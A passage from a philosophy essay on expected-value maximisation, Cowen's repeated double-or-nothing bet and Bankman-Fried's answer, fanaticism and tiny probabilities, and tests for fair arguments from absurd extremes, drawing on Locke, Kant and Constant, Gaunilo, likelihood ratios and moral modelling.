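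Even average and total utilitarianism may agree about most real decisions. Budolfson and Spears cite calculations in which both recommend a higher carbon tax than governments are likely to adopt. They also point out that the average has to include everyone who has ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of 20. Adding 10 billion future people at 50 would raise the average to 22.7, while adding 30 billion at 45 would raise it to 25.8. The average utilitarian therefore prefers the larger future population, even though its members are worse off. But this depends on future people living better than past ones did. If their lives were good but only at 10, the average utilitarian would want as few of them as possible, while the total utilitarian would still want more.

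## Repeated double-or-nothing bets and the maximisation of expected value

Average and total utilitarians disagree about which outcomes are best, but people seldom know what the outcome of a decision will be. Anyone who wants the best outcome therefore also needs a rule for comparing gambles, and the usual rule is to maximise expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that will certainly save one person with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The first has an expected value of 1 life and the second 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives, so the second charity is the better choice under this rule, although it will probably save nobody.

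Many people find that acceptable, at least for charities. Critics push the rule to its limit with a bet usually credited to the philosopher Thomas Hurka. You can press a button that has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. If the world survives, you can press again.

### The arithmetic of the bet

Let the world's present value be 1. Pressing the button once has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, slightly better than leaving it alone. If you win, the world is worth 2, and another press has an expected gain of 2%, so under the rule you press again. But the world survives a series of presses only if you win every one.

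| Presses | Chance that the world survives | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | About 6 in 10³⁰ | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

As the number of presses increases, the expected value grows without bound and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. The last column keeps rising only because the world becomes so valuable in the rare cases where it survives.

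By the rule, whatever number of presses you choose, one more would have been better. Never stopping has an expected value of 0, because you will lose at some point with probability 1. So there is no best plan. The objection also applies to a finite number of presses. By the rule, ten presses are better than none, even though they destroy the world 99.88% of the time.

### Bankman-Fried's answer and the collapse of FTX

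In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about the bet. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had become one of the largest donors to effective altruism. The podcast Conversations with Tyler released their conversation that March as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that he should.

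Cowen then described the game, with a second Earth as the prize. Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know the offer was genuine, but agreed to set these doubts aside. Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence. (The St Petersburg paradox is a puzzle about a coin game that has an infinite expected payout but that hardly anyone would pay much to play.) Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

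Bankman-Fried never explicitly said he would keep playing, but his reply makes little sense unless he would. He had already accepted risk neutrality without setting any limit, so Cowen's extreme case was not one he would have rejected. When Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he would refuse, he named none and said only that infinite values confused him, as they confuse everyone who thinks about them.

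FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried was sentenced for fraud in March 2024. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a live report of the sentencing, in which Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as someone who would bet all life on Earth on a coin toss. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had known his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, and that the funds "were not his to use".

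The judge thought the attitude to risk was worth mentioning alongside the crime, but that is not a finding that one caused the other. Greed or carelessness could have produced the same conduct. Risk neutrality doesn't explain the crime by itself, since a risk-neutral person can gamble with his own money. To spend other people's deposits, he must also believe that good enough ends justify it, or not care whether it is justified.

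His ties to effective altruism are better established. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) describes him as an active part of the movement and says that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, seems to have influenced his career direction. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, had presented him as a good example on its podcast, and withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse. But his involvement in the movement doesn't show what motivated him. The questions listed for Clearer Thinking's interview with MacAskill, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024), still included whether Bankman-Fried had ever really believed in the movement's principles.

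### A warning about maximisation

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay warning effective altruists that maximisation is perilous. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a bad idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise the good, but they disagree about what that is and can't reliably measure it. Someone who took the aim literally might decide that honesty or loyalty to colleagues mattered only when it served that aim.

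He recommended moderation and a plurality of values, and thought most effective altruists already lived that way, since their actions were less one-dimensional than their writing. After the collapse, he said he would keep most of the essay but make this part less reassuring. The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of the movement, told 80,000 Hours that even on utilitarian assumptions, people usually meet diminishing returns when they go from doing most of the good they can to attempting the maximum.

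Karnofsky's worry resembles the result about machines that maximise an incomplete proxy and sacrifice whatever the proxy leaves out. The worry is sound as practical advice, but it doesn't answer Cowen. The prize in the bet is twice as much of *everything* worth having, whatever that turns out to be, so a player with a perfect account of the good would face the same choice. The fault, if there is one, must lie in how expected-value maximisation handles risk.

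### The train to crazy town

Peter McLaughlin argued soon afterwards, in *Getting on a different train* (2022), that moderate effective altruists have a deeper problem. He borrows other writers' image of a "train to crazy town", on which each stop is a stranger implication of utilitarian reasoning. The Repugnant Conclusion is one stop, and Hurka's bet is further along. Most passengers want to get off somewhere, but McLaughlin doubts that they can, because anyone who reached the first stop by impartially adding up welfare has already accepted every premise that leads to the last.

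He supports this with a result from Cowen's 1996 paper. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except possibly the amount of well-being, and we keep adding well-being to B while leaving everything else unchanged. Either B eventually becomes better, in which case well-being can outweigh rights, friendship and every other value, or each addition counts for less and less, so that no amount is ever enough. Effective altruists dislike the first result, but the second conflicts with their belief that helping a million people matters far more than helping a thousand. Any theory that gives well-being some weight and can compare every possible pair of options must accept one of the two.

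Anyone can construct new absurdities the same way, by starting with an obvious choice and then adding a huge number of tiny improvements to the worse option. These improvements can be bits of pleasure, extra people or small chances of a prize.

MacAskill usually replies by appealing to moral uncertainty, arguing that people should spread their confidence over several moral theories and look for a compromise. McLaughlin answers that the compromise is itself a system for weighing everything on one scale, so the theory that assigns the largest stakes will dominate it. This is true of the best-known method, but his claim that no method escapes the problem is too strong. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares several methods and finds that one, Highest Median, avoids it completely.

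Suppose you are 90% confident in common-sense morality, which gives pressing the button a score of −10, and 10% confident in a theory that gives it 1,000. Both give not pressing it a score of 0. The average score for pressing, weighted by your confidence, is −9 + 100 = 91, while the median is −10, so you would press if you went by the average but not if you went by the median. The drawback of using the median is that if you were 49% sure an act was an atrocity, the severity of the atrocity would make no difference to your decision.

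McLaughlin proposes dropping the requirement that every pair of options be comparable. Well-being and friendship may be valuable in different ways, and in some cases there may be no fixed amount of one that is worth a given amount of the other, so people have to use their judgment. He cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that there can be a principled reason to draw a line somewhere even if there is no principled place to draw it. One of his readers asked why principles need to cover every situation, when effective altruists only need them to cover the decisions they face.

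This seems right, and it also weakens the railway image. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say which hair a man has to lose to become bald. The lack of an exact stopping place is a problem only for someone who says that a single formula settles every case, as Bankman-Fried did, and most effective altruists don't say that.

### The devil's tickets

Most people find Cowen's bet easy to refuse because each press carries a 49% chance of disaster. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of offers that are much harder to refuse. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years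 that works with probability less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

Each exchange looked like an excellent deal, yet together they swapped a certain year of life for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risk must respond in one of three ways:

- **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first. A reckless theory will give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
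- **Timidity.** At least one exchange was a mistake. A timid theory will sometimes refuse a slight drop in probability, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Like the impossibility theorems about populations, the proof covers theories nobody has thought of yet. Maximising expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, since each of the devil's exchanges multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But people who reject that rule still have to accept one of the three options.

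Beckstead and Thomas offer a second example to show that timidity isn't common sense, though it may sound like it. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. Someone alters the mechanism so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people, while the other 1% malfunction and save only 999. That is clearly an improvement. After the next alteration, a normal win saves 100,000 and a malfunction saves 998. After 1,000 alterations, a malfunction saves nobody, and the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. Anyone who prefers the original ticket has to say which alteration made things worse.

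### Ways to refuse the bet

One repair is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose the world can never be worth more than 10 times what it is worth now. Once its value reaches 8, the player stops, because another press has an expected value of only 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. But he still presses the button three times before that, accepting an 87% chance of destroying everything for an expected gain of 6%. To make him refuse the first press, the limit has to be below about 1.96 times the world's present value, which means that a second Earth as good as ours would add less value than the first one has.

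If value has an upper limit, how much an act improves the world can also depend on distant events. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if wonderful things in remote galaxies long ago had already brought value close to its maximum, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would be a trivial improvement. Average utilitarians have a similar problem, because whether adding a person raises average welfare depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

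Another repair scores outcomes by the logarithm of the number of Earths, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a player who uses this score will never press. He will also refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, however large the benefit, and he can't rank any real options, because they all carry some such risk. He can avoid this by adding 1 to the number of Earths before taking the logarithm (to base 2), so that an empty universe scores 0 and one Earth scores 1. He then turns down a 51% chance of two Earths, but he accepts a 51% chance of three, which score 2, because its expected score is 1.02. Cowen can restart the game by offering three Earths, then 15 (which score 4), then 255 (which score 8), and so on, unless the score has an upper limit.

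A third approach ignores very small probabilities. It doesn't change the choices of a player who decides one press at a time, because 51% and 49% are never small. If he compares whole plans and ignores any chance below one in a million, he rules out 21 presses but allows 20, after which the world has a 1.4-in-a-million chance of surviving. The approach also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, as Beckstead and Thomas show. "Ten years of happy life" may count as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as billions of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. Their improved version ignores only the most extreme results at either end, except to break ties, but it is still timid.

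The philosopher Christian Tarsney looked for a less arbitrary line in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). He starts from stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. When people are very uncertain about how much value exists elsewhere, this principle often favours the option with the higher expected value, without requiring them to take every tiny chance of a vast reward. The method doesn't fit Hurka's bet well, because the button puts all the value there is at stake, so there is no value elsewhere that the bet leaves unaffected.

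Someone can also refuse to press the button because nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. A rule against such gambles, known as a side constraint, forbids even the first press. Similarly, a rule against spending other people's deposits would have protected FTX's customers whatever its owner thought about risk. But drivers and surgeons impose small risks on people every day, so the rule needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and choosing one raises the old problem about small probabilities. Like the ban on killing that would stop Smart's ruler, the rule also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a risk-neutral utilitarian who followed it would still be glad if the button were triggered without anyone pressing it. The rule also doesn't apply to the devil's tickets, where the only life at stake is your own.

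### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that the reckless answer is the least bad of the three. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. She can spend it on malaria nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may fill the universe in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's sense, is the view that for any probability above zero and any modest sure benefit, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

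He admits that this sounds absurd but distrusts that reaction. In one study, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. If people can't tell these probabilities apart, their feelings about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ are weak evidence. This is a fair point about positronium, but it hardly applies to Cowen's bet, because people understand odds slightly better than even.

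Wilkinson concedes that a person could reject the devil's sequence of exchanges without much embarrassment, but he puts more weight on what else that person must accept. One of his principles is that multiplying all the prizes by the same number doesn't change which of two gambles is better. The player whose values stopped at 10 broke this principle, because he pressed the button at 1, 2 and 4 but refused the same odds at 8. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either break this principle or let tiny differences between gambles reverse their judgments.

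He also argues that their rankings will depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. In some cases they will decline to rank two gambles even though they know they would rank them the same way whatever they learned about the past. He defends the Egyptian argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objected that we only live once. He argued that maximising expected value works in the long run, and nobody lives long enough to count on a one-in-a-trillion chance coming up. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns the whole world, where countless people make separate decisions, so even fanatical choices will turn out well overall if enough people make them. But that reply relies on the gambles being independent, and in Cowen's game each bet stakes everything won so far, so the first loss ends the series for everybody.

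Infinite values raise a second difficulty. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a fanatic should in practice spend all his effort on tiny chances of infinite value, because he can't be certain that infinite value is impossible. Barrett adds that it would be suspiciously convenient if all such chances cancelled out exactly. Wilkinson's donor knew which project to fund, but a real donor who reasoned this way would have to search for the slightest reason to think one action was more likely than another to bring an infinite reward, and would meanwhile neglect every ordinary good.

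In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that even people who doubt fanaticism should behave like fanatics, because far more is at stake if it is true than if it is false. The argument works only for people who settle their moral uncertainty by something like expected value, which is the method in dispute. Beckstead and Thomas had already treated a similar result as a problem for that method. Tarsney's short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) examines the arguments on both sides and extends the question to losses. A fanatic should give up any finite amount of value to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large catastrophe, as well as to gain a tiny chance of a sufficiently large reward.

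### A guide to good decisions, or the definition of one

Many people use expected value because it works. Suppose a donor divides $1 million into a million separate bets of $1, each with a 51% chance of doubling and a 49% chance of disappearing. She will almost certainly finish about $20,000 ahead, as expected value predicts. If she instead stakes the whole sum on one bet and keeps staking whatever she has, each round still has an expected gain of 2%, but after ten rounds she will almost certainly have nothing. If she wants to do well in the end, expected value is a good proxy for that goal until she repeatedly stakes everything. She can call the repeated bet a case of extremal Goodhart and keep using expected value where it works.

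Bankman-Fried couldn't say that, at least if he meant what he told Cowen. For him, a high expected value was the reason to take a gamble, even one that would almost certainly turn out badly, rather than a sign that it would probably turn out well. Anyone who holds that principle has to either accept the ten presses or give up the principle.

A utilitarian need not maximise expected value, because the claim that the best outcome has the most well-being doesn't determine how to compare gambles. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that even if saving twice as many lives is exactly twice as good, the standard axioms of rational choice don't require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved. So Cowen's question challenges risk neutrality more directly than it challenges Bentham's utilitarianism. But a utilitarian who rejects risk neutrality can no longer rely on some of the best-developed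 arguments for total utilitarianism, which assume that maximising expected value is the right way to handle risk.

Most effective altruists are in the first donor's position. A person who gives to a malaria charity because of its expected value makes one small bet among the thousands that other donors make, and if it fails, the others are unaffected. She can refuse Cowen's game without changing her donations. If he asks how large a share of the world she would stake on a 51% chance, she can only give a rough answer.

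## Standards for a fair argument from extremes

Tyler Cowen got Sam Bankman-Fried to accept risk neutrality before describing his bet. Many critics skip this step, as Ninian Smart did in his reply to Popper. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling fair attacks from unfair ones, and the oldest concern whether the opponent ever made the claim being attacked.

### Holding people to their own words

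Schopenhauer's *Art of Controversy*, a nineteenth-century list of tricks for winning arguments, begins with "the extension". The trick is to stretch an opponent's claim beyond its natural limits while keeping your own as narrow as you can, because a more general claim is open to more objections. Schopenhauer once said that the English were supreme in drama. His opponent replied that they were hopeless at music, and therefore at opera. Schopenhauer answered that by drama he meant tragedy and comedy. His general advice is to state exactly what is in dispute. A later trick is to contradict an opponent until he exaggerates, then refute the exaggeration as if it were his original claim.

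This advice works well for claims with obvious limits, such as a claim about drama, but a total utilitarian's "greatest sum" has no natural limit.

Critics can also be unfair without misquoting anyone. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out in 2006 that besides the familiar straw man, which distorts a view, there is another kind, in which a critic picks the view's weakest defender and claims to have refuted them all.

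John Locke described a safer method in 1689, which is to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* quotes this passage from his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke said people already called this an argument *ad hominem*. The term now usually means a personal attack, but ICAR's *Ad hominem*, another entry in the French dictionary of argumentation, traces the older idea to Aristotle's advice to look for contradictions in what an opponent says and does. The critic doesn't have to believe the premises, so Cowen could argue from risk neutrality without being risk-neutral.

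An argument from concessions works only against people who made the concession. Locke also noted that proving an opponent wrong doesn't prove your own view right. Longaker, in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, finds that Locke tolerated such arguments in his public debates about religious toleration but objected to guilt by association, which he saw as a threat to tolerant discussion. By Locke's standard, Cowen could fairly use Bankman-Fried's own principle against him, but nobody could fairly reject effective altruism just because Bankman-Fried belonged to it.

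Modern theorists of dialogue try to specify exactly what a speaker has conceded. In 1970 Charles Hamblin described each speaker as having a public list of commitments that grows and shrinks during the conversation. In a 1995 book, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe examined when a speaker may take a commitment back. They also allowed for commitments that a speaker has never stated and may not know he has, which a critic can reveal by asking questions. Leahy's question about the false vacuum could have revealed such commitments if he had followed it up.

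A critic may fairly insist on the literal wording when his opponent relies on it elsewhere. If a utilitarian argues from "the greatest sum" that trillions of future people matter enormously, he can't call the phrase loose when Parfit points out that a huge population living drab lives could have the greatest sum. Literal wording also matters when somebody will carry it out literally, as an executor does with a will or a machine with its objective. In most other cases the critic should first ask what the speaker meant, since people don't always choose their words carefully, for example when answering questions on a podcast.

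### Constant, Kant and the missing limit

Even an opponent quoted in his own words may have left out a limit that he would have accepted if anyone had mentioned it. The French politician and author Benjamin Constant thought that adding such a limit would rescue the duty to tell the truth. In a 1796 pamphlet, he wrote that this duty, if taken "singly and unconditionally", "would make all society impossible". As proof he cited a German philosopher who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend of yours he is chasing is hiding in your house.

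The editor's introduction to the Cambridge edition of Kant's *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy* explains that a note in the 1797 German translation identified the philosopher as Kant. Kant accepted that he had said this "somewhere or other", so the claim was his, at least once he had adopted it. He replied the same year in the essay, which an older translation calls *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, and quoted much of Constant's argument.

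Constant wanted to keep the duty. He thought we should never give up a principle we know to be true, however dangerous it looks, and that if it seems impossible to apply, we are missing an intermediate principle. His example was the principle that nobody should have to obey laws he had no part in making. In a small community everyone can attend and vote, but in a large country this would cause chaos. The missing principle is that people can take part through representatives. Constant thought that if a lawmaker overlooked this and ruined the country, it would show the lawmaker's incompetence and prove nothing against the original principle.

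For truth-telling, the missing principle was that duties correspond to rights. We owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. The murderer therefore has no right to an honest answer.

This is a good way to treat an argument from extremes, because it explains the bad case and keeps the rule for ordinary life. But the new limit needs the same scrutiny as the old rule. Suppose the police ask an accountant whether his employer has been stealing from customers. The truth would injure the employer, so by Constant's wording the police have no right to it and the accountant may lie. Constant would presumably reply that he meant *unjust* injuries. That is reasonable, but then we need an account of justice to know when we may lie.

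Kant refused to limit the duty to tell the truth and accepted the consequence. He held that we owe truthfulness to everyone, and that a lie wrongs humanity in general because it weakens the trust on which contracts depend. Constant had charged that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would be disastrous for society. According to the University of Oslo's announcement of a talk by the philosopher Jens Timmermann, *Kant and the supposed right to lie*, Kant's core argument was that lying, or a right to lie, would itself be disastrous.

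Neither Constant nor Kant proved his claim about society. If everyone answered murderers honestly, it would be harder to hide from one, but most of social life could go on as before. People could also know that their neighbours would lie to a murderer and still trust them to repay a loan. Kant also imagined that the friend had slipped out unnoticed. If you say that he isn't at home, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street, and your lie will have contributed to his death. This could happen, but a murderer is much more likely to find his victim if you tell him where the victim is.

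In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), Timmermann reports that interpreters have called Kant's essay "grotesque", "shocking" and "morally perverse". Kant couldn't have blamed careless wording, since truthfulness, as Timmermann notes elsewhere, was Kant's prime example of a strict duty. The murderer case is therefore a real objection to Kant. If readers are more certain that the friend deserves protection than that the duty has no exceptions, they should reject the duty as Kant stated it.

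### Gaunilo's island and proving too much

An argument proves too much if it would also refute something we know to be true, or establish something we know to be false. The classic example concerns a proof of God's existence by Anselm, an eleventh-century monk. He defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. According to LibreTexts' *Anselm's Ontological Argument and Gaunilo's Lost Island*, he reasoned that even a fool who denies God understands this phrase, so such a being exists at least in the fool's thought. If it existed only there, we could think of it existing in reality as well, which would be greater. But nothing greater can be thought, so the being must exist in reality.

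Another monk, Gaunilo, replied in *Pro Insipiente* ("On Behalf of the Fool") with a story about a lost island, richer and more excellent than any inhabited country. Anyone can understand the description. But Gaunilo thought nobody should accept the argument that the island must exist in reality because otherwise a real country would be more excellent.

In *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, Speaks (2005) treats the reply as a reductio of Anselm's argument. If Anselm's proof were sound, a similar proof would show that the greatest conceivable island exists. No sound proof can show that, so Anselm's isn't sound. Gaunilo doesn't have to find the faulty step, which is useful when an argument looks wrong and nobody can say why.

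But the two arguments have to match at every step that matters. Anselm's defenders say they don't, because there may be no greatest conceivable island, since you could always add another beach. Knowledge and power may have a natural maximum, such as knowing everything, in which case a greatest conceivable being makes sense even though a greatest conceivable island doesn't.

The viewer who parodied Leahy's method with starving puppy-lovers was making the same kind of reply as Gaunilo. Such a parody succeeds only if it applies the same steps to a view the critic himself holds, and the critic has no better answer than his opponent had. Leahy had a better answer because he valued several things. Knutsson's parody of Smart worked better, but only against critics who themselves want to maximise a total.

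### How much an absurd extreme changes the odds

If an argument is meant as a proof, showing that it proves too much defeats it. But a critic may offer an absurd extreme only as evidence that a philosophy is false, and even weak evidence has some value. Nick Beckstead (2013) argues in his dissertation that we should judge moral theories as a careful scientist judges hypotheses, by asking how plausible each theory was beforehand and how likely our observations would be if it were true.

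The same approach shows how much an absurd extreme should count. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a theory is false with the chance that it is true:

new odds of falsity = old odds × (share of false theories with an absurd extreme ÷ share of true theories with one)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Nobody knows the real shares, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 95% of false theories have an absurd extreme, and so do 90% of true ones. The ratio is then 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so finding an absurd extreme hardly changes the odds that a theory is false. If only 10% of true theories have one, the ratio is 9.5.

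| Chance the theory is false, beforehand | Afterwards, if 90% of true theories have an absurd extreme | Afterwards, if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 70% |
| 50% | 51% | 90% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% |

Leahy's critic in effect put both shares at 100%, which makes the ratio exactly 1 and the argument useless. With shares of 95% and 90%, the argument is nearly useless, and the critic would need about 42 independent absurd extremes to match one extreme from the last column. Those extremes are unlikely to be independent, because most of the absurd cases people construct for a theory exploit the same feature.

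In the first set of figures, only 5% of false theories and 10% of true ones have no absurd extreme, so surviving every attempt to find one halves the odds that a theory is false. Passing the test may therefore be useful evidence even if failing it is very weak evidence.

In population ethics, one likelihood ratio can be derived rather than invented. Arrhenius's theorems show that any ranking of populations, even a true one, would violate at least one of his conditions. The ratio for violating *some* condition is therefore exactly 1, so such a violation alone is no evidence against a ranking. Which condition the ranking violates may still tell us a lot.

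A critic can improve his argument by looking for a rarer fault. Suppose 40% of false theories and 4% of true ones give terrible advice about everyday life. Most false theories would pass this test, but failing it would multiply a theory's odds of being false by 10.

The method is weak because we have no agreed list of true moral theories to count. Someone who thinks that values can't be true or false would have to replace "true" with something like "what this person would still accept after careful thought". We also observe only that an extreme *seems* absurd. If our reactions to strange cases are often mistaken, true theories will often seem absurd too, and the ratio will be closer to 1. But to use the formula, both sides have to state their assumptions. A defender who says "every philosophy looks bad at the extreme" is making a claim about how often the true ones do, and should give a reason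 to believe it.

### Moral theories as models with a limited range

A theory can also fail at an extreme because nobody designed it to work there. Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, argues that much of moral philosophy resembles scientific modelling, in which people study a simplified picture of something in order to learn about the thing itself. He gives the example of a formula for the fish in a pond:

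next month's population = 4 × N × (1 − N),

where N is this month's population as a share of what the pond can support. If the pond is 60% full, the formula predicts 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 96%. If somebody tips in so many fish that the pond holds 120% of what it can support, the prediction is 4 × 1.2 × (−0.2), or *minus* 96%. No pond can contain a negative number of fish, but this doesn't make the formula useless for an ordinary pond. It only shows that we shouldn't use it for an overcrowded one.

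Roussos says the same about ethics. A case outside a model's intended range isn't a counterexample to it, and two contradictory models can both be useful. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, want moral philosophers to deliberately do more modelling. *Ethical theories as multiple models* argues that doctors can likewise use several moral theories side by side, as partial descriptions that help with different aspects of a decision.

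The defence can be abused. Arrhenius pressed Roussos on why anyone should trust a theory within a limited range if it fails outside that range. We should feel uneasy about using a theory that sometimes permits torturing children, even in situations with no children in them. Roussos answers that every model fails somewhere, but that "it is just a model" can't be a "Get Out of Jail Free card". The modeller has to draw the boundary for a reason connected with the model's purpose. If a rival does equally well inside the boundary and also gets the torture case right, we should prefer it.

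Some theories can't use this defence. The philosopher Audrey Powers distinguishes moral models, which help us predict what is right, from moral laws, which help to *make* things right or wrong. Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that a true law must give the correct answer in every case, however bizarre, because laws have no exceptions. The same person can hold a law and use a model. He may believe that the right act is whichever one actually produces the most good, but decide by asking which act he *expects* to produce the most, because he can't see the future. If his decision rule goes wrong in a strange case, he can defend it as a model, but he can't defend his belief about what makes an act right that way, nor can Kant defend his rule that we must never lie.

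A limited range also restricts the defender's own arguments. If Verdon said that "growth is good" was a model for civilisations like ours, the false vacuum would be outside its range. But so would a civilisation that uses the power of a whole galaxy, and he could no longer cite his principle as a reason to build one.

Beckstead acknowledges this difficulty. He argues that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, partly on the assumption that each additional good period of history adds as much value as the last. This puts no upper limit on value, so together with risk neutrality it leads to the reckless answer about the devil's tickets. He suggests relying on these assumptions where they give plausible answers and on a more cautious approach where they don't, while generally ignoring far-fetched chances of enormous or infinite value. He calls this the best available option for people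 with our limitations but doesn't claim it is ultimately correct.

Beckstead draws the boundary by asking which answers seem plausible. That is a sensible way to make decisions, but it weakens his argument for anyone who wasn't already convinced. For his argument to work, the value of millions of future years has to fall inside the boundary and the chance of an infinite reward outside it. A critic who also finds the far-future conclusion implausible could draw the boundary elsewhere.

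### One intuition against a simple principle

Even if the claim really is the opponent's own, has no hidden limit and covers the extreme case, we still have to decide how much our horror at the result should count against a principle that works well elsewhere. In *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, Lerner and Leslie (2013) use "generalists" for people who usually side with the principle and "particularists" for those who usually side with their judgment of the case.

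Weatherson (2003) noticed in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that philosophers apply different standards to counterexamples in epistemology and ethics. An old theory says that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and justified, but most philosophers say it wasn't knowledge, and they think such cases refute the theory. Yet few people think utilitarianism is refuted because it sometimes recommends an act that seems wrong.

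Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers' practice is usually better. He judges a theory by how well it fits our intuitions, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it uses important concepts, and how simple it is. People once classed whales as fish because both live in the water. Biologists found more important similarities between whales and other mammals, and most of us readily gave up the old classification. A moral theory might correct us in the same way, as it should have corrected the many people who thought slavery was acceptable.

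On this view, an absurd extreme counts against a theory but rarely settles the matter. It counts for less if our reaction is weak, if the case is far-fetched, or if we can explain why people would react that way even if they were wrong. But Weatherson doesn't say how to weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with our intuitions. The theory that we know everything that is true is beautifully simple, but he rejects it because it gets almost every case wrong. Most disputes about extremes, though, involve theories that get most cases right.

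Beckstead compares the problem to drawing a curve through scattered measurements. In this invented example, y equals x, but the four measurements of y contain small errors. A straight line comes close to all four points, while a more complicated curve, a cubic, goes through them exactly. The last row shows what each predicts for an unmeasured case.

| x | True y | Measured y | Straight line | Cubic curve |
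|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 6 | None | 6.0 | 24.2 |

The cubic fits every small error as if it were part of the truth, and its prediction for the new case is four times too high. Statisticians call this overfitting. If our moral intuitions contain errors, a theory that agrees with all of them is probably overfitted too. Beckstead cites the moral horrors that earlier societies accepted, psychological evidence of bias, and the contradictions among our firmest convictions as signs that the errors are large. He therefore wants us to judge theories by whole classes of cases and not to reject them for a few counterexamples. Beckstead builds on the work of the economist Robin Hanson, who says in *Why health is not special* that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler the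 principles we should prefer. Hanson adds that this might, but need not, lead us all the way to something like utilitarianism.

The formula for noisy measures in the first section gives a rough idea of how far one intuition should move us. Suppose an outcome scores +4 on a principle and −8 on our intuition. If we trust the two equally, the best estimate is halfway between them, at −2, so we should judge the outcome bad. If the intuition's errors have three times the variance of the principle's, we should move only a quarter of the way, to +1, and reluctantly accept the outcome.

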